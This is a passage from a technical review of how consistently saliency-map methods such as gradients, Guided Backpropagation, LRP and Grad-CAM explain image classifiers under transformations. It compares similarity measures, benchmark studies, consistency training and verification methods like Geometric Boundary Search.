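The table gives their results for an ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, before and after adding small random noise, with $k = 1000$ and $w = 3$.

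| Method | Top-1000 overlap | Match within 3 pixels | Match within 3 pixels, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Input times gradient | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Plain gradients come first in the first two columns and third in the last. But much of the rise in the scores comes from chance matches that the tolerance allows. The 7-by-7 squares around a thousand top pixels can cover up to 49,000 pixels, almost as many as a 224-by-224 image contains. If the top pixels of two maps were scattered at random and independently, about 62 percent would match within three pixels, compared with 2 percent under ordinary overlap. Rescaling the plain gradient's scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1 gives 0.37 for ordinary overlap and 0.44 for the tolerant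 version. Real top pixels cluster, so the true chance level will differ, but the unscaled rise from 0.38 to 0.79 clearly overstates the difference.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of maps for photographs of flowers, and reported that 70 percent of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure. This is weak support because they counted an answer in its favour if the person judged the maps to be the same, judged them different but both related to the image, or preferred the map of the altered image. They counted an answer in favour of top-k only if the person preferred the original map.

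How robust networks compare with ordinary ones also depends on the measure. With top-1000 overlap, the plain gradient scored 0.17 on an adversarially trained ResNet50 (one trained on images altered to cause errors) and 0.38 on the ordinary one. With the three-pixel tolerance, the scores were 0.72 and 0.79. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite using Spearman correlation. After they added noise, the correlation between new and original gradient maps was about 36 times as high for robust networks as for ordinary ones. The noise and some of the networks differed between the studies, so the measure may not explain the whole disagreement. The factor of 36 is also hard to interpret by itself, because a ratio becomes huge when the smaller correlation is close to zero.

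Spearman correlation can err in the other direction, overstating how similar two maps are. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) reports that, for images of traffic signs and flowers, the correlation was often too high and did not match what people saw in the maps.

### Reading a value against reference levels

A similarity of 0.6 means little until the tester knows what unrelated maps would score. The simplest reference is noise, so the values below are calculated for two independent maps of equally strong, normally distributed noise on a 224-by-224 image.

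| Measure | Identical maps | Signed noise | Absolute values of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 divided by the length of the expected map | 0 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Pearson or Spearman | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-1000 overlap | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Top-1000 match within 3 pixels | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Taking absolute values raises the cosine between meaningless maps from 0 to 0.64, because two lists of positive numbers always have a positive cosine. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore be fairly good for signed gradients but no better than chance for absolute ones. To estimate the chance level for a real map, the tester can shuffle its pixels, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement, and measure the cosine again.

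Shuffled maps are an easy standard to beat. Maps from unrelated photographs may overlap just because most photographs have their subject near the middle, so the tester should also compare the expected map with maps of other images. Researchers who predict where people look in a picture, and who also call their predictions saliency maps, have long used another image's map as a baseline. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, describe an earlier proposal from that field to choose the measure that best separates a real human gaze map from a random map. A tester of attention maps could likewise choose the measure that best separates slightly disturbed copies of a map from maps of other images.

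Retrained copies of the network give a more demanding reference. Woerl and colleagues measured how much gradient maps vary between networks that differ only in their random starting weights and training order. If SNR is the ratio of the shared signal to the spread, the expected cosine between the maps of two copies is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2}$$

because the random parts of two independently trained networks cancel on average and only the shared part contributes to the numerator. Their average ratios of 0.44 to 0.59 correspond to cosines of about 0.16 to 0.26. With a different training procedure the ratio was 0.79, which corresponds to 0.38, so the level has to come from networks trained in the same way as the one under test. If shifting an image gives a cosine of 0.2, the shift has disturbed the map about as much as replacing the network would. Woerl and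 colleagues checked their ratio against SSIM and found a similar ranking of map methods, apart from one method that looked somewhat worse.

Faint noise gives a reference level at the other end of the scale. In one example, a photograph of a goblet, Bansal and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.47 between the gradient maps of the clean and noisy images on the ordinary ResNet, and 0.81 on the robust one. An SSIM of 0.5 after a translation would therefore be unremarkable for the ordinary network but a sharp drop for the robust one.

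All these comparisons should be reported with the class score. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that a map method should be required to give similar maps only for images that the network treats as similar. They therefore average the L2 distance over nearby images whose score for the predicted class differs from the original's by at most a set amount. The network may classify images differently even when they look alike. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85 percent. A changed map may be correct for those misclassified copies. Comparing only images with similar scores excludes such cases, but the gradients of those images can still differ, as in the earlier swapped-pixel example.

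### Thresholds

Some measures depend on a cut-off. The tester turns each map into a mask of "important" pixels, those above the cut-off, and divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in either. For the maps $(0.9, 0.6, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, 0.4, 0.1)$, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, while a cut-off of 0.3 gives a score of 1 because the masks are identical. Karagoz and colleagues include a version without a cut-off, which divides the sum of the smaller values at each pixel by the sum of the larger ones and gives $1.4/1.6 = 0.875$ here. They found that the effect of the cut-off varied with both the measure and the structure of the map, so a test that uses masks should report results for several cut-offs.

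The other threshold decides how large a distance counts as a failure. Munakata and colleagues set theirs at 3.0 for the L2 distances of raw gradients added up over ten classes. They admit in the 2022 version of their paper that "there are no clear criteria" for choosing it.

Whether a network passes a fixed threshold like 3.0 depends on the scale of its class scores. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the labels unchanged but makes the gradients and the inconsistency 10 times larger, so a network that passed before could now fail. The distance between two maps also can't exceed the sum of their lengths, so if the lengths of all the actual and expected maps add up to less than 3.0, the network passes however badly the maps disagree.

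Dividing by the strength of the expected maps removes this dependence:

$$\frac{\sum_j \|a_j - e_j\|_2}{\sum_j \|e_j\|_2}$$

where $j$ runs over the classes. The result is 0 for identical maps, 1 if the actual maps are blank, about 1.41 for unrelated signed maps of the same strength, and 2 if every sign is reversed. The ratio becomes unstable when the expected maps are themselves almost blank, and a tester should set those images aside.

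The reference levels can then be used to set the threshold. Suppose 95 percent of the maps from unrelated images lie more than 1.2 from the expected map on this scale. A threshold of 1.2 would accept about one unrelated map in twenty, which is too lenient for most purposes. A stricter threshold is the largest distance that harmless faint noise usually causes. Distances between these two thresholds are hard to classify and are better reported as undecided.

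The exact threshold sometimes makes no difference. Under a brightness change, the inconsistency of a ReLU network jumps from one value to another when the image crosses the boundary of an activation region. If it jumps from 0 to 1.41, as it can in the three-pixel network, every threshold from 0 to just below 1.41 gives the same result. Repeating the test with several thresholds shows whether the result depends on the threshold chosen.

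## Which methods and models give consistent maps

On a standard photograph classifier, plain gradient maps are among the least consistent and Guided Backpropagation maps among the most. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (Tětková and Hansen, 2023) reports this result from a comparison of eight methods under six transformations. But the ranking is a poor guide to which maps to trust, because much of Guided Backpropagation's score comes from reproducing the input image.

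### Eight methods on a ResNet50

Tětková and Hansen trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet, picked 500 test photographs and kept the 391 that the network classified correctly. They expected the map to stay the same when they changed an image's brightness, hue or saturation, and to move with the image when they rotated, scaled or translated it. For each transformation they chose a range wide enough to lower the average probability of the correct class by about 10 percent. They rotated images by up to 18 degrees, scaled them by up to 11 percent and shifted them by up to 6 percent of the image's size.

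They transformed each photograph by evenly spaced amounts across the range and computed the Pearson correlation between the actual and expected maps, using only the area present in both images. Plotting the correlation against the strength of the transformation gives one curve, and plotting the probability of the correct class gives another. They shifted each curve so that it equals 1 for the untransformed image, then divided one average by the other:

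$$S = \frac{\text{average height of the correlation curve}}{\text{average height of the probability curve}}$$

If the correlation averages 0.45 and the probability averages 0.95, the score is 0.47. A score below 1 means the map was less stable than the prediction.

| Method | Brightness | Saturation | Hue | Translation | Scaling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.468 | 0.354 | 0.442 | 0.246 | 0.122 | 0.127 |
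| Input times gradient | 0.330 | 0.343 | 0.443 | 0.245 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.636 | 0.327 | 0.229 | 0.209 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.994 | 1.028 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.819 |
| Deconvolutional network | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.449 | 0.437 | 0.434 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.923 | 1.038 | 1.053 | 0.792 | 0.834 | 0.796 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.632 | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.480 |
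| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.662 | 0.972 | 1.006 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.691 |

The three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) apply different rules in different layers. Tětková and Hansen report similar tendencies for two other convolutional networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetV2.

Input times gradient is less consistent than the plain gradient under brightness changes but almost exactly as consistent under rotation, scaling and translation. This fits the earlier two-pixel example, in which brightening the image changed the product but not the gradient.

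Every method did better on colour changes than on movements, but the measure, Pearson correlation, probably exaggerates the gap. Shifting a speckled map by one pixel can ruin its score. Rotation and scaling also require interpolation, which blurs the expected map but not the actual one. A plain gradient map could therefore lose much of its score under rotation even if it followed the object well.

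Dividing by prediction stability also has a weakness, because correlations and probabilities are different kinds of quantity, and a drop of 0.1 in one is not equivalent to a drop of 0.1 in the other. Guided Backpropagation's score of 1.005 means only that its correlation fell slightly less than the probability did.

### Training on transformed images

Tětková and Hansen also tested whether training on transformed images makes a network's maps more consistent. They trained two copies of each design. For one copy, they used random crops, flips and, for two of the three designs, erased patches. For the other, they added TrivialAugment, which applies one random change of random strength to each training image. The two ResNet50s were almost equally accurate, at 79.9 and 80.3 percent, and their maps were almost equally unstable under brightness changes.

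Even the first copy was trained on crops that shift and rescale the object, so the comparison is between some augmentation and more of it. The result still agrees with what Moskalev and colleagues found in small MNIST networks, where training on transformed digits gave nearly the accuracy of built-in invariance but far less consistent maps. They also found that invariance learned this way is fragile. When they gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the predictions of the network trained on transformed digits quickly stopped being invariant, while those of the network trained with a penalty on score differences stayed nearly invariant.

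### Why Guided Backpropagation scores so well

A map can pass every consistency test on a network whose class score doesn't depend on the image. For example, a network can apply the three filters $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ to a two-pixel image and feed each filter's result to two ReLU neurons. The class score adds the output of one neuron and subtracts the output of the other, so the two cancel and the score is 0 for every image.

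Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so its map is the sum of the filters of the active neurons that add to the score. For the image $(1, 0)$, those filters are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the map is $(2, 0)$. For the image $(0, 1)$, the map is $(0, 2)$. The map follows the bright pixel when it moves and stays the same when the first image darkens to $(0.5, 0)$. The plain gradient is zero for all three images, which is correct.

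In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the image itself, whichever class the map is for. A neuron is on only if its filter partly matches the patch of image it covers, so adding up many such filters reproduces the patch. The plain gradient adds some filters and subtracts others, and in the same network it produces noise. Relatively few filters are needed to reproduce the image if they are small. On the order of a thousand 3-by-3 colour filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

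The proof covers random weights, but trained networks behave similarly. On a photograph of a tabby cat, Nie and colleagues computed VGG-16's maps for the top class and several randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, while the Guided Backpropagation maps were almost identical. Adebayo and colleagues used the random-weights test described earlier and a second test that trains the network on randomly assigned labels. They found that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation failed both.

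Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were randomized. The corrected maps depend on the early layers, but randomizing VGG-16's last layer, which determines the class, still left them unchanged.

Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in most versions of LRP, which makes the other high scores in the table suspect as well. The EpsilonPlusFlat version passes only positive contributions back through the convolutional layers, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeated multiplication by such matrices makes different starting signals more and more alike. For example, suppose each layer applies

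$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

to a signal that starts as $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "dog". The cosine similarity between the two signals is 0 at the start, 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. By the time they reach the pixels, the two maps are nearly the same.

Sixt and colleagues tested combined versions of LRP that, like Tětková and Hansen's, use a different rule in the final layers. On VGG-16, the final layers could strengthen or weaken some areas of the map but could not change the details within them. On ResNet50, the network in the table above, the combined rules did not solve the problem.

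Tětková and Hansen separately checked whether the maps mark pixels that matter. They blackened up to 20 percent of each image, starting with the pixels with the highest map values, and measured how fast the class probability fell. All three versions of LRP did well, while Guided Backpropagation and the deconvolutional network did poorly. These LRP results are compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues, because an ImageNet photograph usually has one main object, and a map that outlines it can find important pixels without depending on the class.

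Some evidence favours Guided Backpropagation. Binder and colleagues, who blurred regions instead of blackening them, found it better than plain gradients at identifying what affects the output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images used. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects and a network trained on a task that involved only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. This shows that the method responds to what a network has learned in some settings. Its high consistency is still weak evidence about the model, because a copy of the image would be just as consistent.

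### COSE requires maps to change as well

A metric that rewards only stability cannot penalise a map that never responds to the model. Daroya, Sun and Maji's *COSE* therefore combines two averages. Consistency is the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the actual and expected maps when the transformed image keeps its predicted class. Sensitivity is the average of 1 minus the SSIM when the predicted class changes. The change of class can come from transforming the image or from replacing the trained network with an earlier state saved during its training. The final score is their harmonic mean:

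$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give a COSE of 0.64.

The experiments cover two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, Swin and ViT. Each had two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet with labels and the other pretrained on it without labels. The five datasets contain everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and Caltech 101), bird species (CUB200), flowers (Oxford 102) and satellite images (EuroSAT). Training used the same kinds of transformation as the test.

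Four of the seven map methods are new to this report. BlurIG is a variant of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image, and Guided IG is a variant that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to weight the feature maps. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. The table gives each method's average score over the five datasets, in percent, calculated from the scores in the paper.

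| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| BlurIG | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Guided IG | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |

Grad-CAM has the highest average consistency and the highest overall score, 64.7 percent, followed by BlurIG at 63.2 percent. Its lowest score was 44.0 percent, on ResNet50 with bird species. Telling similar birds apart depends on small details, and Grad-CAM tends to mark a large area whichever species the network predicts.

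The paper concludes that transformers give better explanations than convolutional networks, and their average score is higher for every method. But much of the gap comes from ResNet50. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, scores higher than both transformers with Grad-CAM++ and higher than Swin with Guided IG. The transformers' advantage is also largely in sensitivity. For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the convolutional networks were slightly more consistent, so the COSE results give no reason to expect a transformer's Grad-CAM map to follow a moving object better than a convolutional network's.

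Sensitivity assumes that a map should change whenever the prediction changes, which is doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, the network classifies a transformed photograph of a flamingo as an ibis. The map changes too, which improves its sensitivity score. But a network could base both predictions on the same head and beak, and then a correct map might barely change. Speckled maps also get high sensitivity scores simply because they have a low SSIM with almost anything.

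### Where the two studies agree and clash

Guided Backpropagation and LRP gave the most consistent maps in Tětková and Hansen's study, and Grad-CAM did in COSE. Neither study tested the other's top methods, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other. The studies share only one method, Integrated Gradients, and one network design, ResNet50. Integrated Gradients ranks third of seven in COSE and sixth of eight in Tětková and Hansen's averages, but these ranks mostly reflect which other methods each study tested.

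A map's resolution strongly affects its consistency score. Grad-CAM's coarse grid produces smooth maps, which score well even when they fail to follow a small shift. Plain gradient maps are speckled and lack this advantage. Reducing the detailed maps to the coarser resolution first is one way to make the comparison fairer. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), which repeats Tětková and Hansen's test with the same six transformations, averages pixel maps over segments of the image to compare them with methods that rate whole segments.

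The distance measures also differ. A large empty background raises the SSIM used in COSE, but not Pearson correlation. COSE leaves a transformed image out of the consistency average if its predicted class changed, while Tětková and Hansen keep it and divide by the drop in probability.

The studies agree that colour changes and movements pose separate problems. In COSE, stronger colour changes made the maps less consistent, but the strength of a movement made little difference. Downsampling could explain this, because a one-pixel shift may already disturb the map as much as a ten-pixel shift. The paper does not test that explanation.

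### Results from medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten map methods on skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using four convolutional networks and four transformers. They expected the map to stay the same under the three image changes they call natural: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise.

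The study compared maps using SSIM, L2 distance and a new measure that tolerates small displacements. The new measure replaces each value with the mean of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, scales both maps to a total of 1 and measures how much they overlap, from 0 to 1. Lowering the contrast gives the clearest test because it barely changed ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions, which was 90 percent, compared with 91 percent on the original images. In this test, Grad-CAM++ maps scored 0.94 on the new measure and 0.95 on SSIM, while SmoothGrad maps scored 0.77 and 0.62.

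The order can reverse on L2 distance. With VGG16, Grad-CAM++ had a distance of 23.1 and SmoothGrad 6.0, although Grad-CAM++ was ahead on both other measures. Repetto and colleagues take this as a reason to use several measures. A simpler explanation is that they did not divide the distance by the strength of the maps. A 224-by-224 map with a value of 0.5 everywhere has an L2 norm of 112, compared with about 11 for a map with a value of 0.05 everywhere. The broad maps of Grad-CAM++ can therefore be a larger distance apart than maps with a few bright points.

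The results for JPEG compression and speckle noise are harder to interpret. ResNet50's accuracy fell to 77 percent with JPEG compression and 73 percent with speckle noise, so some of the changed maps may correctly show why the prediction changed. The ranking of the two transformer methods also depended on the measure. For a ViT on JPEG images, AttnLRP scored higher than LibraGrad on SSIM (0.76 versus 0.42) but lower on the measure that tolerates displacement (0.59 versus 0.79).

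Repetto and colleagues also designed noise to disrupt the maps without changing the label, altering each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. With this noise, Grad-CAM++'s score on ResNet50 fell to 0.62, while SmoothGrad scored 0.78, about the same as when contrast was lowered. So a method that is steady under ordinary changes may still be easy to manipulate.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the map method. They changed the network instead of the image, comparing maps from before and after fine-tuning on chest X-rays. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows how much the marked areas overlapped and, in brackets, the Pearson correlation between the maps.

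| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 (0.220) | 0.643 (0.386) |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 (0.368) | 0.690 (0.345) |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 (0.403) | 0.383 (0.506) |

InceptionV3 has the highest overlap with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately, and DenseNet201 has the highest with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap with both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call the change in ranking a complete reversal. But by correlation, which they mention only briefly, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both methods. Anyone who claims that a network is stable therefore has to specify the distance measure as well.

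The consistency of Grad-CAM++ maps depends heavily on the model. Grad-CAM++ scores far higher on ConvNeXt than on ResNet50 under COSE, but in the contrast test by Repetto and colleagues, its SSIM was 0.95 on ResNet50 and 0.58 on ConvNeXt. Both results can be right, because COSE penalizes maps that change too little.

Training can also improve one kind of stability while worsening another. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* finds that adversarial training gives sparser maps that change less when the input contains noise. But it can worsen output stability, which measures how much the map changes relative to the network's output. Smoothing the network's feature maps during training restored this stability and kept most of the sparseness.

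### Training networks for consistent maps

Instead of testing a finished network, a developer can add inconsistency to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{dist}\big(\text{map}(t(x)),\ t(\text{map}(x))\big)$$

where $t$ is a transformation such as a flip and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. This changes the network, whereas the DAVE method of Wróbel and colleagues makes the map more consistent and leaves the network alone.

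In 2019, Guo and colleagues introduced the idea of comparing the maps that one method gives for differently altered versions of an image. According to *ATCON* (Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues, 2022), Li and colleagues extended it to different images with similar features, and Xu and colleagues combined consistency across altered images with consistency across a network's layers. Wang and Wang (2021) built a self-explaining model, which produces its own map, and designed that map to transform with the image. Tětková and Hansen object that this requires a special model, while the usual map methods work on existing networks.

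Mirzazadeh and colleagues use "consistency" to mean agreement between two methods on the same image. They compute a Grad-CAM map, use the Guided Backpropagation map to mask the image, and compute Grad-CAM again on the masked image. They then fine-tune the network, without labels, to raise the correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps. On short video clips of hospital patients, with at most 32 training clips per class, this raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by up to 6.6 points. Since Guided Backpropagation partly reproduces the image, the training may work by steering the network towards prominent shapes. That could well help when examples are scarce, but it does not show that the two maps now describe the model correctly.

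Two methods by Pillai and co-workers, GC (2021) and CGC (2022), train for consistent Grad-CAM maps. Training on a gradient map takes a lot of computing resources, because the map is itself a derivative and has to be differentiated again. In a comparison by Jiao and colleagues, fine-tuning a ViT with CGC took 64 gigabytes of memory, while ordinary fine-tuning took 34.

Jiao and colleagues avoid gradient maps and train on the order in which their search selects image regions. Suppose the search on the original image selects the dog's head first and then its paws. On the flipped image, the matching regions should win at the same steps. If $q_i(r)$ is the value of adding region $r$ at step $i$, and $r_i^*$ is the region that should win, every other region adds the penalty

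$$\text{ReLU}\big(q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)$$

If the margin $\delta$ is 0.1 and the correct region scores 0.6, a competing region that scores 0.55 adds a penalty of 0.05, and one that scores 0.4 adds none. A further penalty applies if the selected regions together give the class a score below 0.7. Training uses only images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area, to avoid reinforcing bad evidence.

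Moskalev and colleagues' penalty constrains the class scores instead of the maps, yet it made the maps consistent. It also made the network less sensitive in general. They prove that, in a linear network, this kind of training can reduce the largest response to an input change but never increase it. The penalty reduces the weights along the difference between an image and its transformed copy, and it does not increase them in other directions to compensate.

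### Can the test still judge a network trained to pass it?

A plain gradient is the exact local slope of the class score, so if it follows the object on new images, the network's sensitivity does too. Developers usually also want to conclude that the network relies on the same evidence before and after the transformation, but training can raise the consistency score without making this true. For example, shrinking all the class scores lowers the L2 distance between raw gradient maps without changing any predicted label. A network that always relies on a vertical band in the middle of the image also passes every horizontal-flip test.

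In a comparison by Jiao and colleagues, training ViTs to be consistent under one map method did not make them more consistent under another. They trained the ViTs with GC or CGC to give consistent gradient-based maps, then measured stability with their own region search, which neither method had trained on. ViT-B's stability was 0.14 before this training, 0.14 after GC and 0.13 after CGC.

Their own training raised the stability score from 0.14 to 0.27, but training and measurement used the same search and the same transformation, a horizontal flip. The selected regions also shrank, which affects the score by itself. Stability here is the overlap between the regions selected before and after a flip, with a penalty if together they cover more than two thirds of the image. Before training, the regions covered 55 percent of the image on average, and two unrelated regions of that size would score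 about 0.08. After training, the regions covered 24, 31 or 37 percent, depending on which of the paper's tables is used, and unrelated regions of those sizes would score between 0.14 and 0.23. A good part of the increase could therefore come from size alone.

Jiao and colleagues also tested how well maps from a different method, the gradient-based Grad-ECLIP, located the object, with mixed results. On ViT-B, the share of the map inside the object's box rose slightly, from 0.740 to 0.750, but the rate at which the map hit the object fell slightly, from 0.866 to 0.864. Both figures had risen clearly with their own search.

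After consistency training, a fair test therefore needs a map method and transformations that the training did not use. Predictions on altered images are also useful because they do not depend on any map. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, ViT-B had an error score of 42.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.8 with GC, 39.0 with CGC and 38.8 with the method of Jiao and colleagues. Training for consistent maps made the networks somewhat more robust, even where their evidence was no more stable than before according to the region search.

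## Testing and proving consistency over a range of changes

A consistency test at a few brightness levels can miss a failure that lies between them. Take an image with a single pixel of value 0.8 and the score

$$f(x) = x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.53) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.57)$$

Darkening the pixel by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 leaves the gradient at 1, but darkening it by an amount between 0.23 and 0.27 makes the gradient −1. A tester who darkens in steps of 0.1 never sees the sign flip. Smaller steps still leave gaps, though narrower ones, and combining changes multiplies the number of tests. Trying 100 brightness levels with 100 shifts takes 10,000 images for every original.

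A tester can sample many changes to an image and look for failures, or try to prove that no change in a whole range causes one. Sampling works on large networks but can't rule out failures, whereas proofs can, but so far only on small networks.

### Searching for failures with metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing lets a programmer check a program without knowing the right answers. For example, they can check that $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ without knowing either value. For image classifiers, the usual check is that an altered photograph gets the same label as the original. *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2022) also requires the label to be based on the same parts of the image.

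They find those parts with DeepLIFT, a saliency method that divides the classifier's output among the pixels. They keep the pixels with high contributions, fill small holes and delete isolated specks to leave a few connected regions. After undoing any movement of the image, they divide the area the two sets of regions share by the total area they cover. If the result is below 0.2, they conclude that the classifier has switched to relying on different parts of the image.

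In one example, a network labeled a photograph "hummingbird" because of the bird's head and body. Rotating the photograph by 90 degrees did not change the label, but the marked region was now a flower with a similar outline. When everything except the flower was erased, the network still labeled the image "hummingbird". In another example, brightening a photograph of an ambulance left the label unchanged, although the siren and the cross no longer contributed to it.

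Yuan and colleagues tested ten networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They blurred, brightened, rotated and shifted the images, added simulated weather, changed the artistic style and added noise designed to cause errors. Only about 1.5 percent of the altered images got a different label. Among the rest, 20 to 30 percent had a saliency-map overlap below 0.2, so checking only the labels would have missed far more changes than it caught.

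Yuan and colleagues count all these cases as defects, which is probably too strict, because a network may switch between several good pieces of evidence for the same label. The threshold of 0.2 came from 15 doctoral students, who compared pairs of marked regions and nearly always judged the regions different in pairs that scored below 0.2. Their answers show that the regions look different to people, but not that the classifier uses different evidence.

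A separate check tested whether the network relied on the marked regions. Keeping only those regions preserved the label in about 96 percent of images, and removing them changed it in at least 91.8 percent. If the regions in the original and altered images barely overlap, removing the new regions leaves most of the old ones visible. A changed label then suggests that the old evidence was no longer enough. The shape of the removed areas can also distort the network's prediction, so comparing the results with those from removing random regions of the same size would strengthen the check.

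### Attention robustness

Yuan and colleagues alter each image at randomly chosen strengths, so a pass says nothing about the strengths in between. Munakata and colleagues aim to cover all of them. Let $\eta$ be a range of transformation strengths, such as every darkening from 0 to 0.3, and let $\delta$ be a threshold. The network has attention robustness on $\eta$ if

$$\text{ai}(x; \theta) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \eta$$

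where $\text{ai}$ is the attention inconsistency defined earlier. Classification robustness is the matching property for labels: the label stays the same for every $\theta$ in the range.

Treating every pixel as free to vary would make the search needlessly hard. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, but if the tester only darkens it and adds a patch of varying density, two numbers describe every possible result. Munakata and colleagues therefore build the transformation into the network as extra layers at the front, an idea from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. For a two-pixel image, the layer that darkens by $b$ is

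$$\text{ReLU}\left( \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} b \\ x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

The proof concerns one particular image, so the pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are constants and only $b$ varies. A patch adds its density to the pixels in a rectangle, and a translation blends the original with the shifted image. Each is linear in its parameter. Keeping pixel values between black and white takes two ReLU neurons per pixel, or 1,568 for a 28-by-28 image.

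### One map per region

The neurons' on/off conditions now divide the range of strengths instead of the space of images. With two parameters, the range is a rectangle cut into polygons. No neuron switches inside a polygon, so the classifier's gradient map is constant there.

Munakata and colleagues derive this by dividing the score's rate of change by each pixel's rate of change. That step is invalid when several pixels change together, and it divides by zero at a pixel clipped to black. The conclusion is still correct, because the gradient can't change while all the classifier's neurons keep their state.

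Under a brightness change, one sample therefore settles a whole polygon, because the expected map is constant there too.

Within a polygon, a translation moves the expected map while the actual map stays constant, so the inconsistency varies, as it did for the three-pixel network between two whole-pixel positions. Because the distance is convex, its largest value in a polygon is at a corner, and an optimiser can find the smallest. The whole polygon passes if the largest value is at most $\delta$ and fails if the smallest is above $\delta$. Otherwise, part of the polygon passes and part fails.

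### Following the boundary

A two-pixel example shows how the polygons fit together. We start with the image $(0.8, 0.2)$, add a patch of density $p$ to the second pixel, and then darken both pixels by $b$, where $p$ and $b$ are between 0 and 1. One class has the score $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 0.6)$ and a rival class always scores −0.1, so the label never changes. The map should also stay the same, and the threshold is 1.

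| Part of the range | Second pixel | Map | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b \le p + 0.2$ and $p + b < 0.8$ | Above black | (2, −1) | 0 |
| $b > p + 0.2$ and $b < 0.5$ | Clipped to black | (2, −1) | 0 |
| Everything else | Varies | (0, 0) | 2.24 |

A patch of 0.7 and darkening by 0.4 each pass alone, but together they turn the neuron off and leave the map blank. Testing each change separately would miss this failure.

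A program could visit every polygon in a small network, but larger networks have too many. Munakata and colleagues' method, Geometric Boundary Search, instead looks for the outermost boundary, the farthest edge of the passing area that connects to the original image.

1. Start at the original image, where all strengths are 0, record which neurons are on, and write the polygon as a list of linear inequalities.
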